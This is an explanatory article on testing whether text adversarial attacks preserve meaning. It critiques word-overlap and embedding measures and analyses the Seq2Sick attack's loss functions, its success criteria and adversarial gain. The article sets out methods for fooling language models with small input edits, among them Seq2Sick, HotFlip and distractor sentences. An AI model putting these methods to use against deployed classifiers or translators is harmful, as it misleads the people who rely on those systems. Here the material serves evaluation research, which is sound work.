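# Word overlap and embedding similarity as tests of meaning preservation in text adversarial attacks

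## What it means for a text attack to preserve meaning

A text adversarial attack alters a language-processing model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from a copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model correctly labelled the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

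This counts as an error by BERT only because the two lines mean the same thing. If the attack had changed "skip" to "see", positive would have been the right answer and the attack would not have exposed an error. Measuring how often an attack succeeds therefore requires deciding which of its alterations kept the meaning. Some attacks try thousands of alterations on a single text, far too many for people to read, so researchers have mostly relied on automatic measures. These either count the words or characters that two texts share, or compare numerical representations of whole sentences.

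### Why images pose less of a problem

The study of adversarial examples began with images, where the size of a change is enough to judge whether meaning is preserved. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed every pixel of an image by the same tiny amount, each in whichever direction raised the model's error. In their best-known demonstration the amount was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the model's output changes because the small effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε can change the total by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A cap on ε serves as a test of meaning preservation because an image changed by less than the cap still shows what it showed before.

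Text has no such cap. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot move gradually from one word to another as one can between shades of grey. Models represent words as lists of numbers, and an attacker could add noise to those, but the result usually matches no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The attacker therefore has to swap, add or delete whole characters or words. Readers can see these changes, except when the attacker uses text-encoding tricks such as the invisible characters in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021). A small edit can also change the meaning a lot, as when one word turns Shakespeare's "summer's day" into "winter's day", an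 example from Morris and colleagues.

### The input side and the output side

For models that produce text, such as translation systems, meaning matters in both the input and the output. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) states that an adversarial example should preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. A researcher therefore needs evidence that the altered input keeps the meaning of the original input and that the new output differs in meaning from the original output.

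Evaluating an attack without checking whether the input kept its meaning gives absurd results. If an attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation should change, and a large change in the output is a sign that the system works. The output side is also easy to neglect, because with a classifier it only involves checking whether the label changed. But two translations can differ in every word and both be right, or differ because the first was wrong and the second is better. Michel and colleagues therefore measure both outputs against a human reference translation and count only a loss of quality.

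### Word overlap

The simplest measure is the fraction of words that the original and altered texts share. If an attack changes "the film is good" to "the film is bad", the texts share three of four words and score 0.75.

BLEU, devised in 2002 to score machine translation, also uses runs of consecutive words. It computes the share of the altered text's runs that also occur in the original, for runs of one word, two words and so on, usually up to four. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the score if the altered text is shorter than the original. In the example, the shares are 3/4 for single words, 2/3 for pairs and 1/2 for runs of three. Their geometric mean is 0.63, and there is no deduction because the texts are the same length. The one run of four words does not match, so the usual version would give zero unless the software smooths the result. BLEU is erratic on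 single short sentences. It also counts only exact matches, so replacing "film" with "films" lowers the score as much as replacing it with an unrelated word.

chrF, from 2015, applies the same idea to characters, usually in runs of one to six with the spaces removed. "thefilmisbad" contains ten runs of three characters, and seven of them also occur among the eleven in "thefilmisgood". Precision, the share of the altered text's runs that match, is then 7/10. Recall, the share of the original's runs that match, is 7/11. Averaged over all six lengths, precision (P) is 0.69 and recall (R) is 0.62. The common variant chrF2 gives recall more weight and combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which comes to 0.63 here. Since "film" and "films" have most of their character runs in common, chrF scores them as close, with no need for a dictionary.

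Neither measure uses the meanings of the words. The table compares "the film is good" with four altered texts, one for each combination of high or low overlap and kept or changed meaning.

| Altered text | Shared words | chrF2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film is fine | 3 of 4 | 0.61 | kept |
| the film is bad | 3 of 4 | 0.63 | reversed |
| what a fine movie | 0 of 4 | 0.11 | kept |
| my train left early | 0 of 4 | 0.09 | unrelated |

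The word count does not distinguish "fine" from "bad", and chrF2 wrongly ranks "bad" above "fine" because "bad" ends in the same letter as "good" and is one letter shorter than "fine". The paraphrase "what a fine movie" scores only slightly higher than a sentence about a train.

Which of these errors matters depends on whether overlap is used to compare inputs or outputs. For inputs, high overlap is taken as evidence that the meaning is unchanged, so the harmful error is to accept "the film is bad" as a rewording of a positive review. The classifier correctly changes its label, but the attack is counted as a success. For outputs, low overlap is taken as evidence that the meaning has changed. If an attack counts as successful whenever the new output shares no word with the old one, a harmless rewording such as "what a fine movie" is recorded as a failure of the model.

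### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding. Its developers train it so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings u and v, one multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

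Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a sentence concerns films and one for approval. With invented values, let "the film is good" be (3, 1), "the film is bad" be (3, −1), and the paraphrase "what a fine movie" be (1, 2). The cosine between the first two sentences is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.80. The cosine between the first sentence and the paraphrase is (3 + 2) / (√10 × √5), or 0.71. That is an improvement on word overlap, which would be zero because the two share no words. But "the film is bad" still scores higher than the paraphrase, because it and the original are both mostly about films.

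To turn such a score into a test, a researcher sets a similarity threshold, the lowest score at which an altered text counts as keeping its meaning. In the invented case, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the reversal, because the paraphrase scores 0.71 and the reversal scores 0.80.

The same thing happens in real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers without such labels. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters had scored the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine recent encoders placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally.

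The headline is a bad case, but not an isolated one. Cao negated sentences throughout a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the true partner above the negation about 77% of the time for pairs rated nearly equivalent, but only about half the time for pairs rated roughly equivalent. The embeddings therefore reflect the word "not" to some extent, but topic and sentence structure affect them more. Cao attributes part of this to the rating scale, which grades pairs largely by shared topic.

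The problem is worse in long sentences, where one small word has less effect on the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a sentence of more than forty words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the SONAR encoder. Negating one of the two sentences then raised the similarity to 0.98.

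A threshold chosen for one encoder also cannot be reused for another. For pairs that people rated as having almost nothing in common, most of the encoders Cao tested gave values between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. A cut-off of 0.8 that is strict for one model can therefore be almost meaningless for another.

Researchers routinely use both kinds of measure. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) presents a software library that builds attacks from interchangeable parts. A "goal function" checks the model's output, and separate "constraints" compare the altered input with the original. The available constraints include limits on BLEU and chrF, as well as two widely used sentence encoders, InferSent (2017) and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE, 2018).

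### Keeping the meaning and keeping the correct answer

Attackers care about preserving meaning mainly because it should keep the correct answer the same, so that a changed output must be an error. This usually holds, but Morris and colleagues describe a task where it fails. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, and an attack changes "why" to "wherefore". The meaning is the same, but the correct label may now be Early Modern. If so, a perfect test of meaning would still accept the change, and a model that correctly switched its answer to Early Modern would be marked wrong.

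Conversely, an attack can change what a text conveys while leaving the correct answer alone. Jia and Liang (2017) did this deliberately in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. One of their paragraphs, about the Super Bowl, came with a question about which quarterback had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. They added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered Jeff Dean. The new paragraph contains a claim that the old one did not, so it would fail a strict test of sameness. It is still a fair test of reading, because the added sentence does not contradict the correct answer. Across sixteen published models, such additions cut the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between given and correct answers, from 75% to 36%. People lost only 3.4 points when the added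 sentence was picked at random from those that human checkers had approved.

Jia and Liang contrast their attacks on reading models with attacks on image models. An image model that fails is oversensitive, meaning it reacts to a change that makes no difference, whereas their reading models were overstable, meaning they failed to react to a change that mattered. An encoder that gives a sentence and its negation nearly the same embedding is also overstable, so it is a poor tool for testing other models.

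Some current work checks the two properties separately. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack on text classifiers, measures similarity of meaning by the cosine similarity of USE embeddings. It then has GPT-4o classify each altered text and records how often the result matches the correct label.

### What a test has to get right

An altered text preserves meaning if people accept it as meaning the same as the original, and an automatic test can misjudge this in two ways. A false acceptance passes a text whose meaning has changed, which inflates the attack success rate and makes the model look more fragile than it is. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, could miss the change when an adjective is replaced with its antonym. A false rejection discards a faithful paraphrase, which lowers the success rate and makes the model look more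 robust than it is. Raising the test's similarity threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and human ratings are needed to measure how often each occurs at a given threshold.

Low error rates on ordinary sentence pairs are still not enough, because an attack selects the alterations that pass the test and also change the model's label. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 alterations of film reviews, of which 100 keep the meaning and 900 do not, and the test passes 90 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. A sound classifier seldom changes its label on a faithful paraphrase, so suppose it does so for 3 of the 90. It often changes its label, correctly, when the meaning has changed, so suppose it does so for 30 of the 45. The attack then reports 33 successes, of which 30 are spurious, even though the test passed only 5% of the alterations that changed the meaning.

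Those figures are made up, but human judges have found similar proportions. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with others that a language model predicts for the gap. Human judges disagreed with the automatic scores, finding that 7% of the sampled texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The 7% may be low for attacks in general, because nearly all of the sample targeted a classifier whose training had included adversarial examples, which leaves fewer real errors to find. The researchers attribute the 63% to the fact that a word can fit the gap and still be the antonym of the word it replaces.

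## The Seq2Sick attack and success by absence of shared words

A translation or summary has no label to check, so researchers who attack a system that writes text must decide how much the output has to change before it counts as an error. *Seq2Sick* (2018, revised 2020) sets a demanding standard by requiring that the new output share no words with the old one. The attack targets sequence-to-sequence models, which read one sequence of words and write another. Cheng, Yi and colleagues tested it on a model that writes headline-length summaries of news sentences and on one that translates English into German.

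The non-overlapping attack, as Cheng and colleagues call it, must produce a wholly new output. Earlier attacks counted any change to the output as a success, even to a single word such as "the" or "a". Cheng and colleagues chose the stricter standard because, they say, their own method could meet the looser one every time. It rules out such trivial successes, although a translation can change every word and still be correct.

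### The loss

The model writes its output one word at a time. At each position it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in the simplest case it writes the word with the highest score. To get rid of the old output, the attack needs an input for which every old word loses to some other word. Cheng and colleagues turn this into a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal:

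L = Σₜ max{ −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max zₜ(y) }

Here sₜ is the word at position t of the old output, and zₜ(sₜ) is the score that word now gets at that position. The inner maximum is the highest score of any other word y. The difference is positive while the old word has the highest score and negative once another word scores higher. Suppose the fourth word of the old summary is "river", with a score of 8, and the next-highest word scores 6, so the difference is 2. If an altered input lowers "river" to 5 and raises "recedes" to 9, the difference becomes −4.

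The attack minimizes a sum over every position in the old output, and the margin ε limits how much each position can lower it. With ε set to 1, the −4 counts only as −1. Widening that lead doesn't lower the sum further, so the search turns to positions where the old word still scores highest. The sum is lowest when some other word outscores the old one by at least ε at every position. A larger ε makes those leads more secure but takes more computation.

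### The penalty on changed words

A completely unrelated input would also lower the loss, so Cheng and colleagues penalize changes to the original. The model represents each input word as an embedding, and the attack shifts these embeddings. If δᵢ is the shift applied to word i, the penalty, called the group lasso, is the sum of the lengths ‖δᵢ‖.

Attacks more commonly penalise the squared length of the shift, but this suits text badly. A shift of 0.1 then adds a penalty of only 0.01, so the optimisation moves nearly every word a little. The attack must then replace each shifted embedding with that of a real word, which changes most of the sentence. Without the square, the same shift adds a penalty of 0.1, and a word moves only if this lowers the loss by more than the penalty, so most words stay unchanged.

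The shifted embeddings have to be turned back into words. Cheng and colleagues first tried finding the best shifts and rounding to the nearest words at the end. This failed every time in a test with 100 news sentences, where the aim was to make chosen words appear in the summary. Their final method rounds to real words at every step, and a second penalty keeps the shifted embeddings close to real words between roundings.

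### The keyword attack

The second attack in *Seq2Sick* succeeds when chosen words appear in the output. Cheng and colleagues motivate it with a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. Changing a single word in the German translation, from "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests), reverses the meaning.

For a single keyword k, the loss is

L = minₜ max{ −ε, max zₜ(y) − zₜ(k) }

where y now stands for any word except k. The difference has the opposite sign from before, because the attack wants this word to win. It also takes the minimum over positions where the first loss took a sum, because the keyword has to win at only one place. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses. Two keywords could then compete for the same place, so once a keyword holds a position, the loss for the others excludes it.

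### Results

The table gives the results of the non-overlapping attack. Input BLEU compares the altered input with the original, so a high value means most of the wording is unchanged.

| Data | Average input length | Success | Words changed | Input BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (summaries) | 30.1 words | 86.0% | 2.17 | 0.828 |
| DUC2003 (summaries) | 35.5 words | 85.2% | 2.90 | 0.774 |
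| DUC2004 (summaries) | 35.6 words | 84.2% | 2.50 | 0.816 |
| Multi30K (translation) | 11.5 words | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |

The attack changed about one input word in thirteen for summaries and almost one in three for translation. In translation, BLEU fell much further because each changed word also breaks the runs of words around it. One published example changes "A child is splashing in the water." to "A children is unionists in the water." Counting the full stop as a word, six of eight single words match, as do three of seven pairs, two of six three-word runs and one of five four-word runs. That gives a BLEU of 0.38, close to the average. Of the four results, translation has the highest success rate but the weakest evidence that the attack preserved the input.

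The keyword attack follows the same pattern. With one keyword, it succeeded on at least 99.6% of the summaries and all of the translations, while changing about two words. With three keywords, success fell to between 37% and 43% for summaries and to 69.6% for translations. The three-keyword attack changed an average of 5.3 words in the translation inputs, nearly half the sentence, and the changed inputs had a BLEU score of 0.205.

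These models were LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues found that the success rate with one keyword was 17% lower against a transformer.

### Comparing outputs position by position

Cheng and colleagues say their attack produces an output that "shares no overlapping words with the original output". Their loss does not enforce this, because it only compares words at the same position. An old word can reappear at a different position without increasing the loss. The success test has the same gap, since it counts a summary as changed if it differs from the original at every position.

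One successful Seq2Sick attack changed the summary "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river". Both summaries contain "river", but the test does not count the match because the word is fourth in the first summary and sixth in the second.

An unchanged sentence can pass in the same way if a single word is added at the front:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
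| Old output | floods | on | yangtze | river | continue | |
| New output | the | floods | on | yangtze | river | continue |

All five positions of the old output now hold a different word, so the attack has succeeded. Adding "the" at the start works for any sentence that does not already begin with "the" or contain the same word twice in a row. It is also a natural change for a model to make, because the model picks each word partly based on the words it has already written, and after an extra first word it can continue with the old sentence shifted by one position. The standard therefore counts this addition as a success, even though it was meant to exclude changes to "the" and "a".

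Any output that shares no words with the old one also differs from it at every position, so the reported success rates are upper limits for the standard that Cheng and colleagues announced. They did not report how many successes would survive the stricter check. Of the four examples they print for the non-overlapping attack, only one would:

| Old output | New output | Shared words | Score in TextAttack |
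|---|---|---|---|
| asia 's leaders are a man of the world | a vision for the world | a, the, world | 5/9 |
| milosevic orders army back to barracks | nato may not attack kosovo | none | 5/6 |
| floods on yangtze river continue | flooding in water recedes in river | river | 5/5 |
| Ein Kind im Wasser | Kinder sind in der Wasser (then a hyphen and an unknown-word marker) | Wasser | 4/4 |

The last column refers to TextAttack's goal function based on the Seq2Sick loss. Its code cuts the longer output to the length of the shorter one, counts the positions at which the words differ, and divides by the number of words in the old output. The attack succeeds only if the result is 1. The sentence with "the" in front scores 5/5 and passes. A new output that is shorter than the old one can never pass, however different it is. Of the four examples, this goal function accepts two that share a word with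 the old output and rejects the only one that does not. TextAttack's own version of Seq2Sick uses this goal function and swaps words one at a time without using gradients.

Readers who know the attack only from summaries would not expect this. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the goal as an output with no overlap with the ground truth. This repeats the announced standard and adds a second misunderstanding about what the output was compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with the model's old output, which may itself have been wrong, not the ground truth.

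The first example in the table shows why that matters. The news sentence describes the Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad as a man with a bold vision who wanted to push his country to the forefront of world affairs. The summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" is poor, and "a vision for the world" is arguably better. The attack still counts this change as a success. Comparing both outputs with a human reference, as Michel and colleagues did, would at least allow for the possibility that the output had improved.

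### Whether the inputs kept their meaning

In the Mahathir example, the attack changed only one word, but it turned "asia 's leaders" into "lynn 's leaders". In the Milosevic example, it replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", so the sentence no longer reported that he had ordered the army back to barracks. In the translation example, the attack changed "child" to "children", and the model correctly replaced "Kind" with "Kinder", although the new German sentence is ungrammatical.

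The penalty also favours replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's, but the embeddings come from the model under attack. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words close together in such a space need not have similar meanings. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) found that this was a serious weakness when they adapted Seq2Sick to a different goal, cutting a translation's BLEU score by more than half. Among the attacks that succeeded, the altered inputs had an average USE similarity to the originals of only 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the translator and language, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for their own attack, TransFool. They concluded that the successful Seq2Sick examples were not valid, and human raters also judged Seq2Sick's inputs to be less faithful than TransFool's. In one case, Seq2Sick changed a sentence about Oregon enlisting drivers for an experiment into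 text that began "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments".

Their own attack measures closeness with a language model's embeddings. When they used the translator's embeddings instead, with settings chosen to give about the same success rate, average similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78. So the choice of embeddings explains some of the loss in similarity. But the figures of 0.52 to 0.60 came from an attack with an adapted goal, so they cannot be applied to the 2018 results.

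A more specific problem with the keyword attack is that it can succeed by putting the keyword's meaning into the input. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam et al., 2023) gives an example where the goal was to get the French word "programme" into a translation. Seq2Sick changed "rescue package" to "rescue Programs", which the translator correctly rendered as "programmes".

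Cheng and colleagues argue that their attack finds words that occurred alongside the keyword in the training data, rather than simply inserting the keyword. Their examples only partly support this. To get "police arrest" into a summary about Boris Yeltsin's respiratory infection, the attack inserted "cops cops" into the news sentence. The new summary, "yeltsin stays home after police arrest", wrongly reports an arrest, but "police" is a fair rendering of "cops".

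Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They ran Seq2Sick with one keyword on 1,418 English sentences and a transformer that translates into Chinese. The attack succeeded 59.17% of the time. They then looked up each Chinese keyword in a bilingual dictionary and checked whether the attack had added one of its English equivalents to the input. It had in 44.22% of the successes. Excluding these cases lowers the success rate to about 33%, which is still an overestimate because the dictionary check detects only one way of changing the meaning.

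Wu and colleagues propose a reversed attack, in which the attacker picks a word in the English input, leaves it unchanged, and tries to make its translation disappear by altering the words around it. A missing word can still mislead here, because "working" may correctly need a different Chinese word once its context changes. The attack therefore counts as successful only if none of the word's dictionary translations appear in the output. They also require the altered sentence to be fluent and meaningful, since a word in a jumbled sentence may no longer have a definite translation.

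### Sentiment as a stand-in for meaning

Cheng and colleagues did check input meaning directly, by sending 500 sentences from DUC2003 to a commercial sentiment classifier. It classified the original and altered sentences differently in 11 cases (2.2%), which they describe as the cases where the meaning differed.

But a sentence can change its meaning completely without becoming more positive or negative, and a good sentiment classifier should ignore most changes of meaning. For example, a test in *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) requires the same label for "I flew in from Delhi" and "I flew in from New York". The test comes from the CheckList method, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied to commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A service that passes this test will give the same label when an attack changes the city where an event takes place.

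The figure also lacks a baseline. If a service labels 80% of news sentences neutral, 10% positive and 10% negative, two sentences picked at random will get the same label 66% of the time. Altered sentences that keep more than nine-tenths of their words should match the originals' labels far more often than that, whether or not the changed words mattered. The 500 sentences came from the summarization data, so the check does not cover the translation inputs, which the attack altered much more.

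Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model predicts more easily. On DUC2003 it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 114 after the non-overlapping attack and 352 after the attack with two keywords. The rise to only 114 suggests that the non-overlapping attack left the sentences about as fluent as before, but perplexity does not measure whether they still reported the same events.

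Sentiment is more useful on the output side, where the aim is to show that meaning has changed. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, argue that a lower-quality translation, or one with an added keyword, may leave the overall message intact. Their attack therefore looks for a translation that a classifier puts in a different class from the original translation. In one example, the altered film review "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting" became French for "light and moving, endless", a clear change from a bad review to a good one.

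This works only if the classifier is right. When the altered review was "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", the translator rendered it correctly, but the classifier labelled the French as positive. To reduce such cases, Sadrizadeh and colleagues require the classifier to favour the new class by a set margin and the BLEU score between the old and new translations to fall below a threshold. The second condition again treats low word overlap as evidence of changed meaning, but low overlap alone no longer makes an attack successful.

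## Adversarial gain and the InferSent measure of semantic change

Soon after Seq2Sick appeared, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Gain* that an attack's success should not depend on whether the old and new outputs share words. They ran Seq2Sick on the same kind of news summaries and found cases where counting shared words was the wrong way to judge success. They proposed instead to measure adversarial gain, the change in the output divided by the change in the input. For summaries, they measured both changes with InferSent, the encoder from *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations* (2017).

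### Where shared words mislead

After an attack, a model's output can share no words with the original output and still be correct. One news line about the Bundesliga, the German football league, read "leading season scorers in the bundesliga after saturday 's third-round games". The attack changed "games" to "periods", and the summary changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The attack counts as a success because the two summaries have no words in common. But the new summary describes the line reasonably well, and is arguably better than the original, because the line introduces a list of goalscorers, not a league table.

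An attack can also make a summary wrong while leaving one of its original words in place. Another line reported that the Palestinian prime minister, Ismail Haniya, insisted his Hamas-led government was still trying to free a captured Israeli soldier. The attack changed "hamas-led" to "gaza-israel", and the summary changed from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue", although the line mentions no truce. Both summaries contain "insists", so the attack failed by Cheng and colleagues' stated standard. Their actual position-by-position test would probably have counted it as a success, because "insists" is the third word of the first summary and the second word of the other.

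If an attack changes the input drastically, a new output may be correct. In a line about South Korea playing Denmark for an Olympic handball medal, the attack replaced seven of nineteen words with "beef", and the summarizer wrote "beef beef beef beef beef beef beef up beef". Henderson and colleagues argue that a measure should allow the model some leeway here. It is hard to say what a correct summary of the altered line would be.

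The keyword attack can also succeed by putting the keyword's meaning into the input, as with "rescue Programs". Henderson and colleagues cite an example from the Seq2Sick paper in which the attack aimed to get the words "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a German translation. It changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" to "A dog is sit with another", followed by a marker for an unknown word. The model's output was "Ein Hund sitzt mit einem anderen", followed by the same marker. This correctly translates the altered sentence, so the attack produced the chosen words without causing a translation error.

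Replacing words only with synonyms can still change the correct answer, though many attacks assume it does not. A small change can move a borderline review from positive to negative, so a classifier that changes its label may be right. Henderson and colleagues also point out that researchers attacking text generators had used incompatible definitions of success, including a missing word, an inserted word and a fall in BLEU beyond some threshold. They wanted one measure that would cover all of these attacks and work without knowing the correct output.

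### The ratio

In control theory, the gain of a system describes how strongly it amplifies a change in its input. Henderson and colleagues adapt the idea to a model f, an original text x and an altered text x′:

β = Dₒᵤₜ(f(x), f(x′)) / Dᵢₙ(x, x′)

The two distances D can be different measures, and each can compare embeddings instead of the texts themselves. A gain of 2 means that the output distance is twice the input distance. The attacker may change the input by any amount, but a large change gives a high gain only if the output changes even more.

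For summaries, both distances are the InferSent cosine distance:

D(u, v) = 1 − |cos(u, v)|

In the earlier invented example, "the film is good" and "the film is bad" had a cosine similarity of 0.80, so their distance would be 0.20. The absolute value keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but it also gives embeddings that point in opposite directions a distance of zero. Henderson and colleagues assume that the similarity is never negative, in which case the absolute value changes nothing.

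For a classifier, they tried two output distances. The simpler one is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that the classifier gave to each label before and after the attack. Suppose a review goes from 98% negative to 98% positive. The average of the two outputs is 50% for each label, and each output differs from that average by

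0.98 ln(0.98 / 0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02 / 0.5) ≈ 0.60

The divergence is the mean of these two differences, so it is also 0.60. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the classifier goes from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in the other.

If the encoder gives both inputs the same embedding, the input distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. Henderson and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator. They print it as "1⁻⁴", which equals 1, but their gains are consistent with 0.0001. The table shows the gains for their six published examples, recomputed with that constant. The last three examples come from film reviews.

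| Change to the input | Input distance | Output distance | Published gain | Recomputed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga: "games" to "periods" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.98 |
| Hamas: "hamas-led" to "gaza-israel" | 0.00 | 0.46 | 4,693.82 | 4,600 |
| Handball: seven words to "beef" | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.59 | 3.66 |
| "fiorentino brio" added | 0.00 | 0.60 | ∞ | 6,000 |
| "dumb" to "ineffective" | 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.94 | 4.92 |
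| "cram cheesy" added | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1.34 | 1.41 |

The constant should have prevented the infinite gain. The other differences are small enough to come from truncating the distances to two decimal places.

### The baseline

A gain of 9.5 is hard to interpret unless we know which gains are normal. To find out, Henderson and colleagues drew two separate batches of real texts at random and paired texts from one with texts from the other. They then calculated each pair's gain as they would for an attack, dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs.

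They estimated the average of these gains with the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples from the measured values, with repeats allowed, and averaging each one. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. By their rule, an attack whose gain exceeds the baseline is more likely to have caused a real mistake.

### Results

For summaries, Henderson and colleagues used news sentences from Gigaword and the model and attack code that Cheng and colleagues had released. For sentiment, they used SST-2, a collection of film review sentences labeled positive or negative. They attacked a convolutional network with HotFlip, a 2017 method that uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace.

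HotFlip originally required each replacement word to have an embedding similar to that of the original. Henderson and colleagues dropped this requirement because it left them with attacks on only 95 sentences. They could then try to attack every sentence and could also add words, though many attempts failed. They considered it acceptable to drop the requirement because a large change in meaning should increase the input distance and so lower the gain.

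The table gives their averages, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Input distance | Output distance | Real pairs | Attack pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | InferSent | InferSent | 2.174 (2.14 to 2.20) | 134.62 (102.31 to 163.05) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Jensen–Shannon | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | 13.75 (−1.93 to 25.32) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Label change | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) | 22.6 (−3.96 to 42.5) |
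| Sentiment | Words changed | Label change | 0.018 (0.016 to 0.019) | 0.241 (0.227 to 0.255) |
| Sentiment | Words changed | Jensen–Shannon | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.008) | 0.121 (0.115 to 0.127) |

The average gain was about 62 times the baseline for summaries and 13 to 19 times the baseline for sentiment. Henderson and colleagues conclude that adversarial gain gives "a decent notion" of how effective an attack is and how susceptible a model is to it.

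### The rule applied to its own examples

Henderson and colleagues do not discuss the problems with applying their rule to their own published numbers. They gave the Bundesliga summary as an example of an output that is still correct, but its gain of 9.5 is more than four times the baseline of 2.174. Under their rule it is therefore a likely mistake, as it was under the word count. With an input distance of 0.05, the output distance would have had to be below 0.11 for the summary not to be flagged.

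InferSent's distance of 0.5 may be fair, since "Games standings" and "Scorers after third-round period" do mean different things. The problem, as in the Mahathir example, is that the old summary was poor and the measure compares the new summary only with the old one.

The gain in the Hamas example is about 4,694 because InferSent gave the two inputs the same embedding, which left only the constant, 0.0001, in the denominator. The new summary is wrong, but that error doesn't explain why the gain is so large. With a constant of 0.01, the gain would have been about 47. With the Bundesliga example's input distance, it would have been about 9.2, slightly lower than the gain in the Bundesliga example, where the summary was still correct.

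The input's meaning had also changed, since "his gaza-israel government" makes little sense. InferSent may have failed to detect the change because it had no word vector for either word, and the version of its code in TextAttack drops such words.

The handball example has the lowest gain of the three summaries, at 3.59. This fits the idea of leeway, but it also means that the reasonable Bundesliga summary looks more suspicious than a string of "beef". The leeway is also small, because 3.59 is still above the baseline. With the same output distance, the gain would have fallen below the baseline only if the input distance had exceeded 0.25. The InferSent distance was only 0.15, even though the attack had replaced more than a third of the words.

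Henderson and colleagues present the "cram cheesy" example from the film reviews as a success for their measure. The attack added these two words to a line that ranked a film among an actor's best screen work, and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. They argue that "cheesy" may have changed the meaning and that the gain of 1.34 is close to that of the real data, so the classifier is less likely to be wrong. But 1.34 is well above the baseline of 0.85 and outside its interval, so the result depends on how far a gain can be from the baseline and still count as close.

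A ratio also brings back the trivial successes that Cheng and colleagues had tried to exclude. If the InferSent distance between two inputs is zero and the output distance is only 0.01, the gain is still 100. That is 46 times the baseline, and a changed "the" or "a" in the summary could be enough to produce it.

### What drives the averages

Attacks with near-zero input distances also dominate the average gains. If one attack in 35 had the same gain as the Hamas example and the rest had a gain of zero, the average would be 134. The average therefore depends heavily on how often InferSent gives the original and altered inputs nearly identical embeddings, which is a property of the encoder and not of the summarizer.

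The sentiment results support the same conclusion. The intervals are narrow when the input distance is the number of changed words, which is at least 1, but very wide when it is the InferSent distance. The InferSent intervals also extend below zero, although a gain cannot be negative because it divides one non-negative distance by another. Both InferSent intervals include the baseline, so taken at face value they do not show that the attacks had a higher gain than real pairs.

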